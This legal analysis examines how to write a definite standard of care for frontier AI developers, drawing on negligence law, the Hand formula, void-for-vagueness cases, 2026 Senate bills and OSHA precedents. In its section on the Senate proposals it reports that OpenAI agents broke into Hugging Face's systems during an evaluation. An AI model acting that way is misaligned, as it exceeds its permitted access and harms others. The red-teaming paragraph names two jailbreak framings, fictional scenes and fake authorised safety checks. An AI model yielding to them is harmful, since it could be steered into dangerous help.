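# Specifying a legally definite standard of care for frontier AI developers

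## Negligence, frontier models and what it means for a duty to be definite

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that requires someone who carelessly injures another person to pay for the injury. The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires. Unless a court or legislature has set a different standard, it is reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably careful actor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, state judges built most of this law case by case, and it covers new activities by default, including the development of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Ramakrishnan concludes in a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. State courts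 have yet to settle whether software is a "product". If it is, the separate and partly stricter law of defective products would also apply.

Negligence law leaves open which precautions count as reasonable. This is a more serious problem when a legislature punishes carelessness with a fine or prison term, because due process requires that a person facing a penalty could have known what the law demanded. A duty is definite to the extent that someone bound by it can work out, before acting, what it requires.

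### Duty, breach, causation and harm

A plaintiff in a negligence case must ordinarily prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates with motorists. A pedestrian hit by a driver who was looking at a phone would have to prove that (1) the driver owed them a duty of care, (2) the driver breached it by not watching the road, (3) they suffered a harm that the law recognises, such as a broken leg, and (4) the breach caused the harm. Causation requires both that the collision would not otherwise have happened and that the link between the breach and the harm was direct enough to make the driver answerable.

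A claim against an AI developer can fail on any of the four elements of negligence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and that courts may disagree about when a developer is responsible for a third party's misuse. Duty is less of an obstacle, because courts now define it so broadly that defendants seldom contest it, as Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. Only breach concerns what the developer should have done differently, including which tests it should have run, for how long, and how it should have acted on the results. A definite standard of care would therefore settle breach but would not resolve the difficulties over causation and harm.

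Courts have had few chances to set a definite standard of care. Ramakrishnan lists a dozen suits in the first wave against chatbot developers, mostly about suicides or delusions rather than large-scale disasters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a role-playing chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let the negligence claim go ahead in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided what reasonable care required.

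Some general guidance does exist. Choi expects courts to compare each developer with a reasonably prudent one. Ignorance of a commonly used technique would then be no excuse, but developers would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that practitioners had not yet taken up. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that the law holds people with superior skill to a higher standard, and would hold a professional AI developer to the care of a prudent expert. These two ideas conflict over the newest testing methods, which a frontier developer's staff know better than anyone but which are also the least established.

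### Damages, civil penalties and crime

A standard of care can operate in three legal settings, and the same words do different work in each.

A tort suit for damages comes after someone has been harmed. The plaintiff must show that breach was more likely than not, and a jury usually decides what was reasonable. The developer learns only afterwards, perhaps much later, whether it was careful enough. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, describes a juror who must decide whether a company chose its tests and safeguards reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. It argues that the field will have changed so much by then that other companies will learn little from the outcome about what to do next. Damages are mostly compensatory, although courts can add punitive damages for egregious conduct.

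A civil penalty is a sum that a defendant pays to the government for breaking a statute, even if nobody was injured. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a citation but has not committed the tort of negligence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text is in the AGORA online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes this kind of penalty. The state's Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

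Criminal law adds the possibility of prison, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. It also usually requires more than ordinary carelessness. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and recklessness requires conscious disregard of the risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer accused of recklessness could defend itself by showing that it followed an accepted industry standard. This defense requires a standard clear enough to follow.

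The requirement of fair notice is strictest for laws that punish, and courts can strike down a penal statute as too vague. But they have tolerated open wording in negligence law for well over a century, and the best-known attempt to make the standard more exact still leaves much of it open.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker, was punctured by its propeller, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the Second Circuit had to decide, among other questions, whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

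Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found "no general rule" in them. He thought that none was possible, because the owner's duty depended on three things that change with place and weather: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

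that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm to be expected without it. Hand put no numbers into the inequality. He relied on what the court knew about a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly shifting barges about in the short January days, and held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the man had some excuse. Whether anyone had to be aboard at night he left undecided.

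The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, keeps the same three factors, in a passage quoted in H2O's open casebook chapter *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*. In practice, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains, one looks at what the defendant did, proposes a specific precaution that a reasonable person would have taken instead, and weighs the burden of that particular precaution.

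Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on an extra round of tests before releasing a model, and the disaster it fears would cost $10 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 100,000, PL is $100,000. The tests cost ten times the expected harm, and a reasonable developer may skip them. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, PL is $10 million and skipping them is negligent. Careful people could defend any estimate in that range, but the answer changes at 1 in 10,000. Harbour masters could estimate P because they had watched many barges break their lines, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so the formula cannot settle whether the law requires the developer to spend the $1 million.

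Two refinements make the formula harder to apply. Tests rarely remove a risk altogether, so B should be compared with only the part of PL that the tests would eliminate. If they would halve the risk, the tipping point moves to 1 in 5,000. The benefits of a model are also as hard to value as its dangers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, which notes that scholars dispute the cost-benefit definition of negligence, expects developers to argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small beside the benefits. It finds it suspect for a company to forecast the good its product will do while pleading that the harm was impossible to predict. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability may discourage developers from investigating their models' risks at all. Under the formula, a developer that measures P carefully is also producing evidence for a future plaintiff.

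### Evaluations, red-teaming and staged deployment

The precautions in dispute are mostly of three kinds.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a chatbot developer might simulate many conversations with distressed users and count how often the model encourages self-harm.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A tester might present a dangerous request as a scene from a novel, or claim to be running an authorised safety check.

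Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively wider groups and deciding at each step whether to continue. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones over concerns about misuse. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic more recently gave a powerful model to custodians of critical infrastructure and certain others before releasing it more broadly. The order matters most when the last step is publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a developer cannot recall weights that anyone may have copied.

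A law must define even a word like "deploy". Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, copy or alter the model, or build it into other software. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company that uses a new model only internally has therefore not deployed it, although separate provisions of the Act address the risks of internal use.

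### General duties, rules and technical standards

"Drive with reasonable care" is a general duty, a broadly worded legal command whose meaning judges and juries decide case by case. "Do not exceed 25 miles per hour" is a rule, whose content is fixed in advance. In an example from Fathom that falls between the two, driving at night is always somewhat risky but usually not negligent, while driving at night far above the limit on a winding residential road may well be. The rule is easier to obey and enforce, but the general duty also covers a driver who keeps to 25 in thick fog, when 25 is much too fast.

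A statute can contain both rules and standards, as SB 53 does. Its definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations is a rule, and so is its 15-day deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk is a standard, because it refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk of certain very large harms, and deciding what is foreseeable or material requires judgement.

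A technical standard is a written specification of practice issued by a standards body, agency or industry group. It isn't binding by itself, but a statute can make it compulsory and a court can treat it as evidence of what careful firms do. A standard can also be vague. Choi's example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists broad aims such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure these aims. If a law required developers to follow such a document, their legal duty would still be vague.

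Courts apply statutory rules in negligence suits through the doctrine of negligence per se. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person is negligent if, without excuse, they violate a statute designed to protect against the type of accident the violation causes, and the victim belongs to the class of people the statute protects. The jury then doesn't have to decide whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution the statute requires. Not every state accepts the doctrine, and the *Restatement* recognises several excuses. One covers violations due to the confusing way a statute's requirements are presented to the public, so definiteness matters even when nobody raises a constitutional challenge.

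The doctrine sets a definite standard only if the statute behind it does. A law that merely told developers to take reasonable care would leave the jury to decide what care was reasonable. A more definite statute might use the proposal in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), under which an AI system's operator would file a record with an expiry date, a level of monitoring and a fallback for when the system has to be withdrawn. An operator who ran the system past that date without renewal, or failed to withdraw it after an alarm, would breach a filed duty, and a court would not need to ask whether the operator had acted reasonably. The filing would not settle whether the operator had chosen the right date, which is harder to judge than whether the date has passed.

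A safe harbour protects a party from liability, or presumes that its care was adequate, if the party does specified things. Without one, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer can obey every regulation and still lose a negligence suit. SB 53 has a small provision of this type. A developer that includes the disclosures required at release in a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies already publish with a new model, is "deemed in compliance" with that requirement. The protection covers only the duty to publish. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises a panel discussion, lists broader safe harbours among six tools that participants put forward.

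### Three questions for any wording

A proposed duty is definite enough if the developer can tell beforehand whether it complies and two competent inspectors would agree on the answer. The duty is worth having if compliance also reduces the risk.

The question of what a developer can know beforehand is about fair notice. The Hand formula gives poor notice whenever P is as uncertain as in the example above, because the developer cannot find out whether it has met the standard until a jury has chosen a value for P. Agreement between inspectors is a check on arbitrary enforcement. If two qualified people examine the same records and reach opposite conclusions, the penalty depends on which of them was sent.

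When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider how far a person can determine, before training or deploying a model, whether the Act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria concern only who falls under the Act. A count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model meets them fairly well, but it doesn't measure how careful the developer was.

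Whether a duty reduces risk is a separate question, and the evidence on it is thin. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US-based experts because the effectiveness of legal and policy measures remains uncertain. A duty can easily be perfectly definite and nearly useless. For example, a law could require every developer to put 1,000 test questions to a model before release. Each company would know whether it had complied, and inspectors would agree, but a developer could satisfy the law with easy questions. A duty to "take reasonable care" has the opposite problem. It covers every precaution worth taking, including those that nobody has invented yet, but identifies none of them in advance.

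## What fair notice requires, and of which laws

The classic statement of fair notice comes from a dispute over labourers' pay. An Oklahoma statute required contractors on public works to pay "not less than the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". An employer who paid less faced a fine or three to six months in jail, and each day counted as a separate offence. The General Construction Company was building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, and paid its 25 labourers $3.20 to $6.50 a day. The state's labour commissioner put the current rate at $3.60 and threatened to prosecute, although his own survey of local employers had found daily wages from $3 to $4.05.

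The company sued to stop him and won. Under the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Const. Co.* (1926), a criminal statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how it applies. The Court found Oklahoma's law vague in two ways. The current rate was a range of wages that varied with the work and the worker, and the law did not specify whether an employer had to pay the lowest, the highest or some average. "Locality" had no defined boundary either. People would disagree about how far it extended from the bridge, so a conviction would depend on the impressions of whichever jury heard the case.

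Oklahoma had defined a legal duty by local custom, but local employers did not share a single custom. A statute requiring AI developers to test their models as thoroughly as is "current in the industry" could fail for the same reason if the leading companies tested to different depths. Justices Holmes and Brandeis agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the company was not breaking the law by any measure available near Cleveland. Their reasoning leaves open whether the state could have punished an employer who paid less than everyone else in the area. If it could, a statute can use custom to set a minimum even where practice varies.

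### Restraint on enforcers

*Connally* was mainly about warning the people a law binds. Vagueness doctrine also limits the discretion of those who enforce the law, and a later case shows why. In 1969 police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested two black men and two white women who were driving from a restaurant to a nightclub. McCarl recounts in *Incoherent and Indefensible*, a 2014 critique of the doctrine, that the charge was "prowling by auto", a phrase that does not appear in the city's vagrancy ordinance. The ordinance did cover "habitual loafers" and "common night walkers", among many others. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance, both because ordinary people could not tell what it prohibited and because it encouraged arbitrary arrests.

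The Court has since said that restraining enforcers is the more important of the two requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) gives the example of a law that required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification. Each officer could decide what was credible, and the law might have been upheld if it had listed acceptable documents.

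A prosecutor deciding whether to charge an AI company could have as much discretion as a patrol officer, despite having more time and more lawyers. After any serious incident, an expert can name a test the developer did not run. If the law required only "adequate" testing, the prosecutor could bring a case against almost any developer whose model had caused harm, and could decline to charge a favoured one.

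### Trade terms and settled meanings

In *Connally*, the Court explained that it had upheld laws that used technical terms well enough known to the people they covered, or words with a settled common-law meaning, even if that meaning involved a matter of degree on which estimates might differ.

The cases that the Court cited for technical terms included *Hygrade Provision Co. v. Sherman* (1925), in which dealers challenged a New York law against falsely selling meat as kosher with intent to defraud. The Court thought that the trade understood the word and that the intent requirement protected dealers who made honest mistakes. Another was *Omaechevarria v. Idaho* (1918), in which the Court upheld a ban on grazing sheep on range that cattle usually occupied. Idaho's law depended on custom as much as Oklahoma's did, but stockmen who knew the country could tell which range cattle had been using,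 whereas nobody near Cleveland could have identified a single local wage. By this reasoning, a statute can safely require "red-teaming" or "evaluation" only to the extent that practitioners agree on what those words mean.

Reasonable care is an obvious candidate for the exception for common-law terms, so a law that uses the phrase is less likely to be found vague than one that invents its own standard. It is less clear that the phrase keeps its settled meaning in a new industry. Some of the Court's decisions on "reasonable" and similar words support using the phrase, and others count against it.

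### Words of degree

In *Nash v. United States* (1913), traders in turpentine and rosin faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act, the federal law against restraints of trade. They argued that they could not know in advance which restraints a jury would consider unreasonable. Justice Holmes replied that a person's fate often depends on estimating "some matter of degree" correctly. A killing may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous the act was, judged by common experience, and someone who misjudges the danger can go to prison. His reasoning comes close to approving criminal punishment for negligence.

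A year later, in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes wrote an opinion holding that a state's antitrust law was too indefinite to enforce against the company. Kentucky's courts had read the state's laws to let manufacturers combine if they charged no more than the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a normal market with fair competition. To comply, makers of harvesting machines would have had to work out what farmers would have paid in a market that did not exist. Requiring this, Holmes wrote, was "to exact gifts that mankind does not possess". He distinguished *Nash* as a case about actual rather than imaginary conditions, and compared it to negligence. He thought that conditions in such cases were about as permanent as anything human, and that a large body of civil precedent and familiar practice made it fairly easy to keep to what was safe.

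*United States v. Cohen Grocery* (1921) concerned a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. A grocer accused of overcharging for sugar could not tell whether the test was cost, normal profit, the market price or what a poor family could afford. The Court held that the law forbade no specific act and fixed no ascertainable standard of guilt.

Yet in *United States v. Ragen* (1942) the Court allowed convictions for wilful tax evasion that depended on whether a company's payments were "reasonable" compensation for services. The criminal law was not too vague merely because a jury had to decide what was reasonable. And because prosecutors had to prove wilful evasion, no one who acted in good faith could be convicted. In *United States v. National Dairy Products* (1963), the Court let a prosecution proceed under a ban on selling at "unreasonably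 low prices" to destroy competition. It read the ban to cover sales below cost made for that purpose, without a legitimate commercial reason.

Words like "reasonable" appear both in laws that courts upheld and in laws they struck down, so such wording alone does not explain the outcomes. The laws that were upheld referred to something a defendant could observe, such as a dairy's own costs, or to dangers people had long experience with. In *Ragen* and *National Dairy*, prosecutors also had to prove that the defendants intended the result the law prohibited. The laws applied to the grocer and the harvester makers required no such proof and gave them no comparable reference point.

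A criminal duty of reasonable care for AI developers would use language that Holmes approved in *Nash*, but much of what he relied on is missing. Methods for building and testing frontier models change within months, and civil suits have produced almost no decisions on what care developers must take. A legislature could partly fill this gap by giving juries a different reference point, such as a developer's own test results or a written protocol.

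### How clear a law must be

Courts demand more clarity from some laws than from others. The leading case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), about an Illinois village that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop challenged the ordinance before anyone had enforced it, and lost. The Supreme Court said that courts should be less strict with economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask the regulator to clarify it. Courts should also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A law is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if it requires intent or knowledge. Courts should be strictest with laws that threaten constitutional rights, especially free speech.

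On most of these points, AI developers have weak grounds for complaint because they are few, rich and well advised. In a 1999 case that McCarl cites, a federal appeals court upheld a rule on military exports partly because it applied to a small group of sophisticated businessmen. Other appeals courts have used similar reasoning in workplace-safety cases and in *FTC v. Wyndham*, a data-security case. A developer might still get stricter review by persuading a court that a duty to test or restrict a model burdens speech.

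However, expertise helps only where experts agree. The Congressional Research Service describes a prosecution under a law against distributing drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones. The court held the law too vague to apply in that case because scientists had reached no consensus on whether the substance qualified. AI researchers could likewise know everything published about evaluations and still disagree about how much testing is enough, so a court would be wrong to assume that their expertise tells them the answer.

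An intent requirement also helps less than it seems to, because its protection depends on what the defendant must know. Suppose a statute punishes a developer that "knowingly fails to test adequately", and a company spends 40 hours on an evaluation that a jury later thinks should have taken 400. If the company only had to know how long it tested, it could be convicted without knowing that 40 hours was inadequate. A recklessness requirement gives better protection, because the company must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The jury would still have to decide what was unjustifiable, but it could not convict a company that had honestly failed to see the danger.

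Rice argues in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* (2021) that this whole system is unworkable. The Court never explained what counts as "economic" or what to do when its factors conflict, as they would for a criminal law governing AI developers. Such a law is economic, which calls for leniency, and criminal, which calls for strictness. Rice adds that a mental-state requirement may make a law clearer but is not a reason for the Constitution to demand less clarity. Rice proposes that courts instead start from the severity of the penalty, then adjust for relevant traits that the regulated people share, such as special expertise. This test is easier to apply to AI. A long prison sentence would require much more precision than a modest fine, and in either case the drafter could use terms that a competent evaluation team understands.

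### Imagined cases and real ones

A defendant can argue that a law is vague as applied to its own conduct, or that it is vague on its face and therefore void for everyone. Courts usually prefer to decide the as-applied question, and they hold that someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot argue that it is vague for others. Under a criminal duty to take reasonable care, a developer that released a powerful model without any testing for dangerous capabilities would probably lose a vagueness challenge. The company that tested for 40 hours would have a much better argument.

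Facial challenges are harder to win. McCarl counted only four criminal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down as vague on their face since the New Deal, outside free-speech cases. Three concerned vagrancy or loitering. In one of those, *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), a plurality contrasted a law that sets no standard with one that sets an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard". A law requiring reasonable care is surely of the second kind.

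*Johnson v. United States* (2015) made facial challenges somewhat easier. Federal law raised the sentence for illegally possessing a gun from a maximum of ten years to a minimum of fifteen if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The definition of a violent felony included a "residual clause" covering any crime that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Earlier rulings had told judges to consider how people ordinarily commit the crime, not how the defendant had committed it. For burglary, a judge would have to decide whether the ordinary burglar enters an empty house by day or an occupied one at night. The judge then had to estimate the risk of that ordinary crime and decide whether it was "serious". The Court held that uncertainty about how to estimate the risk, combined with uncertainty about how much risk was "serious", made the clause too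 vague. It also rejected the idea that a law is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls within it.

The majority took care to limit the ruling's effect on other laws. It objected to estimating the risk of an imagined case. It did not doubt that a legislature may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct, and it quoted Holmes's remark in *Nash* about matters of degree.

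This distinction favours a duty of care in AI, because a jury would look at a particular model, the tests the developer ran on it and the safeguards it chose. A drafter could lose this advantage by penalising the release of any kind of model that "ordinarily" creates a serious risk, since a court would then have to imagine the ordinary frontier model and its ordinary user. Even with a real model, the jury might have to guess the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The model and its test records are actual conditions in Holmes's sense, but that probability looks more like the price of a harvester in a market that never existed. Because the jury can read test results, defining the duty by what the developer did with known results avoids some of this guesswork.

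*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to a similar clause in immigration law. Deportation is formally a civil matter, but a plurality of the justices applied the strict standard used for criminal laws because deportation's consequences are so serious. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the deciding vote, doubted that civil laws should get lenient treatment when their penalties are often harsher than criminal ones. A developer facing a ruinous civil fine, or an order to withdraw its main product, could cite *Dimaya* to argue against the lenient review that *Hoffman Estates* allows for civil laws. But it would have to persuade a court that losing a product is comparable to losing the right to live in a country, and that comparison seems weak.

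### The charge of incoherence

McCarl argues that the vagueness doctrine has nothing to do with vagueness. Vague language is everywhere in law, and courts leave nearly all of it alone. They have mostly struck down laws that let the police harass unpopular people, while vague economic crimes survive. In McCarl's view, judges were protecting substantive liberties and could have reached the same results by saying so. An unsigned 1960 law review note made a similar argument, describing vagueness as a tool judges used to serve other concerns they felt more strongly.

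McCarl quotes a reply by the legal scholar Robert Post, who concedes much of the description but defends the practice. Post argues that courts are often not equipped to give a full constitutional analysis of social relationships, and that the doctrine lets them restrain officials indirectly. Gorsuch defended the doctrine more directly in *Dimaya*, arguing that fair notice is among the oldest parts of due process and that vague laws hand the legislature's job to police, prosecutors and judges.

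*Johnson*, *Dimaya* and *United States v. Davis* (2019), which struck down a third clause of the same type, came after McCarl's article and don't fit its pattern well. None was about vagrants, and two concerned gun crimes. But in all three the problem arose because courts had to imagine a typical offence, which a statute on AI development need not require. McCarl's account still holds up fairly well as a prediction. A court asked to void an economic law because it uses the word "reasonable" will probably refuse. Lawmakers can use that prediction when choosing their wording, but it doesn't help a developer decide how much to test.

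### Compensation, punitive damages and crimes

The doctrine may not apply to a standard of care. Most negligence cases are private suits for compensation, and the Supreme Court has never held "reasonable care" too vague a basis for awarding it.

The vagueness doctrine can also apply to civil suits. In *A.B. Small Co. v. American Sugar Refining Co.* (1925), four years after *Cohen Grocery*, a buyer who had refused a delivery of sugar relied on the same ban on unreasonable prices as a defence to a contract claim. The Court rejected the defence, explaining that its objection in *Cohen Grocery* was to enforcing a standard so vague that it was really no standard, whether or not anyone faced a criminal penalty. Negligence law survives vagueness challenges because "reasonable care" has a settled common-law meaning, illustrated by generations of decisions, and because compensation shifts a loss that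 someone has to bear, whereas a fine or sentence adds one. An AI developer sued for negligence after a disaster therefore has little chance of defeating the claim by arguing vagueness, however uncertain it was about the standard beforehand.

The Constitution limits punitive damages, which are meant to punish, under a different test. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had awarded a buyer $4,000 because his new car had been repainted without his knowledge, plus $4 million to punish the distributor. The state's highest court cut the punitive award to $2 million, which the US Supreme Court still found grossly excessive. The Court reasoned that people must have fair notice of what conduct a state will punish and how severe the penalty may be. It compared the award with the blameworthiness of the conduct, the harm done and the civil or criminal penalties for similar behaviour. The decision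 limits the size of a punitive award against a developer, but it doesn't require a more exact definition of the care that the developer should have taken.

Courts apply the vagueness doctrine most strictly to criminal laws, and a criminal duty of care can be void for vagueness. The nearest precedent to a criminal standard of care for experts is *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979). A Pennsylvania law required doctors performing abortions, at the risk of criminal liability, to use professional skill and care to preserve the life of any fetus that was, or might be, viable. The Court held the law void because doctors could disagree about viability, the law did not clearly require that a doctor be at fault in misjudging it, and it left unclear how far a doctor had to trade the woman's health against the survival of the fetus. Abortion was then a constitutional right, which made the Court less forgiving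 than it would be with a purely commercial activity. Still, a criminal duty for AI developers could easily share the same defects, since experts disagree about which models are dangerous, and a duty of care alone does not settle how much benefit a developer must give up to reduce a risk.

### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the autumn, senators were discussing several forms of liability, each of which would face a different level of scrutiny.

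Compensation would be the mildest consequence. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when the systems cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill's central wording, "failure to exercise reasonable care". Courts would give a law like this their most lenient review because it is economic and civil and borrows its main term from the common law.

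According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were also considering a regulatory duty that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also let the government block models and would override state AI laws. Courts would probably start from the lenient standard for economic regulation here too, but much would depend on procedure. If the secretary had to tell a developer what was missing and give it time to respond before imposing a penalty, that exchange would itself provide considerable notice. A power to block any model the secretary considered unsafe would be harder to defend because it would place so few limits on the enforcer.

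Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy went further. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill at the end of September to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley said the bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Murphy's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". Courts would review the provision on damages for reckless design leniently for vagueness. They would review the criminal provisions strictly, but less so because the provisions regulate commerce, and less so again if prosecutors had to prove a mental state. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports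 a harsher penalty, 20 years in prison, for developers who press ahead with artificial superintelligence. With a sentence that long, a court would look closely at how the law defined superintelligence.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that hacking laws may be hard to apply to AI agents because they require proof of intent and were written for human perpetrators. Congress could solve this by dropping the intent requirement, but such a requirement is one of the things that most often save a vague criminal law from being struck down. In *Colautti*, the lack of a clear fault requirement counted heavily against the statute.

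Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule gives clear notice of who pays damages, and it avoids the problem because a court need not decide how much testing was reasonable. But it gives the developer no guidance on how much testing to do, only an incentive to avoid paying.

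## When a law says only "reasonable": workplace safety, data security and Colorado's AI Act

For decades, regulators in other technical industries have punished companies under duties as broad as "take reasonable care", and the companies have regularly replied that they could not have known what the regulator wanted. The longest series of these disputes is about workplace safety. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces well over a thousand pages of detailed rules and a few very general ones. One general rule made construction employers responsible for "the wearing of appropriate personal protective equipment" wherever there was "an exposure to hazardous conditions", without listing the equipment or the conditions.

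### Custom as a form of notice

In August 1974, employees of B&B Insulation were wrapping a steam pipe 23 feet above the ground at a lumber company. A trailing wire touched an uninsulated power line and electrocuted the foreman. The man beside him received a shock, fell and fractured his skull. OSHA fined B&B $90 for not requiring safety belts. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears appeals against OSHA's citations, upheld the fine by two votes to one, and each member wrote a separate opinion.

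In *B & B Insulation, Inc. v. OSHRC* (1978), the Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine but kept the rule. It read the rule to require only the protection that the employer's industry "would clearly deem appropriate under the circumstances". Of the eleven witnesses, only the OSHA inspector thought the job required belts. The court accepted that custom does not settle what is reasonable in an ordinary negligence suit, but it reasoned that a law meant to prevent accidents works only if employers know beforehand what to do. If the government wanted more care than the industry customarily took, the court said, it should write a specific rule, which would bind every employer equally and benefit from the advice of the industry's experts.

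The Review Commission openly declined to follow this decision. It considered custom useful evidence of what a reasonable employer would do, but held that an industry's failure to deal with avoidable hazards did not excuse the individual employer, a position it repeated in a later case. It upheld citations against S&H Riggers after an inspector saw the company's workers within four feet of the open edge of an unfinished fourth floor. The Fifth Circuit reversed these citations and a similar one against a roofing company in *S & H Riggers & Erectors, Inc. v. OSHRC* (1981).

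The court objected that the Commission had never explained when it would require more than an industry's customary precautions, and so could find a violation whenever it disagreed with an industry. Building contractors had to estimate the cost of safety equipment before bidding for a job. A contractor who assumed that belts were compulsory might lose the work to a cheaper rival, while one who wrongly assumed they weren't might face crippling costs later. The court left room for a reasonableness test that demanded more than custom, if the Commission first explained when it would do so.

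The Fifth Circuit had already recognised an exception for employers with actual knowledge in *Cotter & Company v. OSHRC* (1979), a dispute about steel-toed shoes in warehouses. Knowing about the hazard is not enough for the exception to apply. Everyone in *S & H Riggers* knew that a fall from the fourth floor could kill, but OSHA also had to prove that the employer knew belts were necessary, and it failed. S&H had told its workers to wear belts unless they felt unsafe in them, and the roofing company had used belts on an 18-storey building in high wind. The court refused to treat either precaution as an admission, because that would give employers a reason not to try anything new.

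### The objection that whole industries can be careless

In the Third Circuit's *Voegele Company, Inc. v. OSHRC* (1980), a Pennsylvania roofer relied on *B & B Insulation* and lost. The court quoted a First Circuit warning that a custom test "would allow an entire industry to avoid liability" by keeping its safety precautions inadequate. The Third Circuit treated custom as evidence but asked whether safety experts recognise a precaution as feasible. The First, Fourth and Ninth Circuits also declined to treat custom as decisive. The Sixth Circuit appeared to side with the Fifth, and the Eleventh applied the custom rule and its exception in *Florida Machine Foundry, Inc. v. OSHRC*.

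The Fifth Circuit replied that an industry could not avoid a stricter standard for long, because OSHA could always write one into a rule. That answer works only if an agency has the power to write rules and can keep them current. Rules about falls from roofs stay useful for decades, but a rule naming the best tests for a frontier model might be out of date before the comment period on the proposed rule closed.

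The two sides differed less in practice than in their stated principles. In *Bristol Steel & Iron Works, Inc. v. OSHRC* (1979), the Fourth Circuit held that custom was not controlling but still reversed the citation. OSHA had shown that two workers on a narrow wall, 16 feet above concrete stairs, might fall, but not that a prudent steel erector would have used safety belts there. The Fourth Circuit required the government, when it relies on a general duty, to specify the steps the employer should have taken and to prove that they were feasible and likely to help. In *Voegele*, the roof had an unusual 45-degree slope at its edges, and the court said that the inspector's opinion would not have been enough for an ordinary flat roof.

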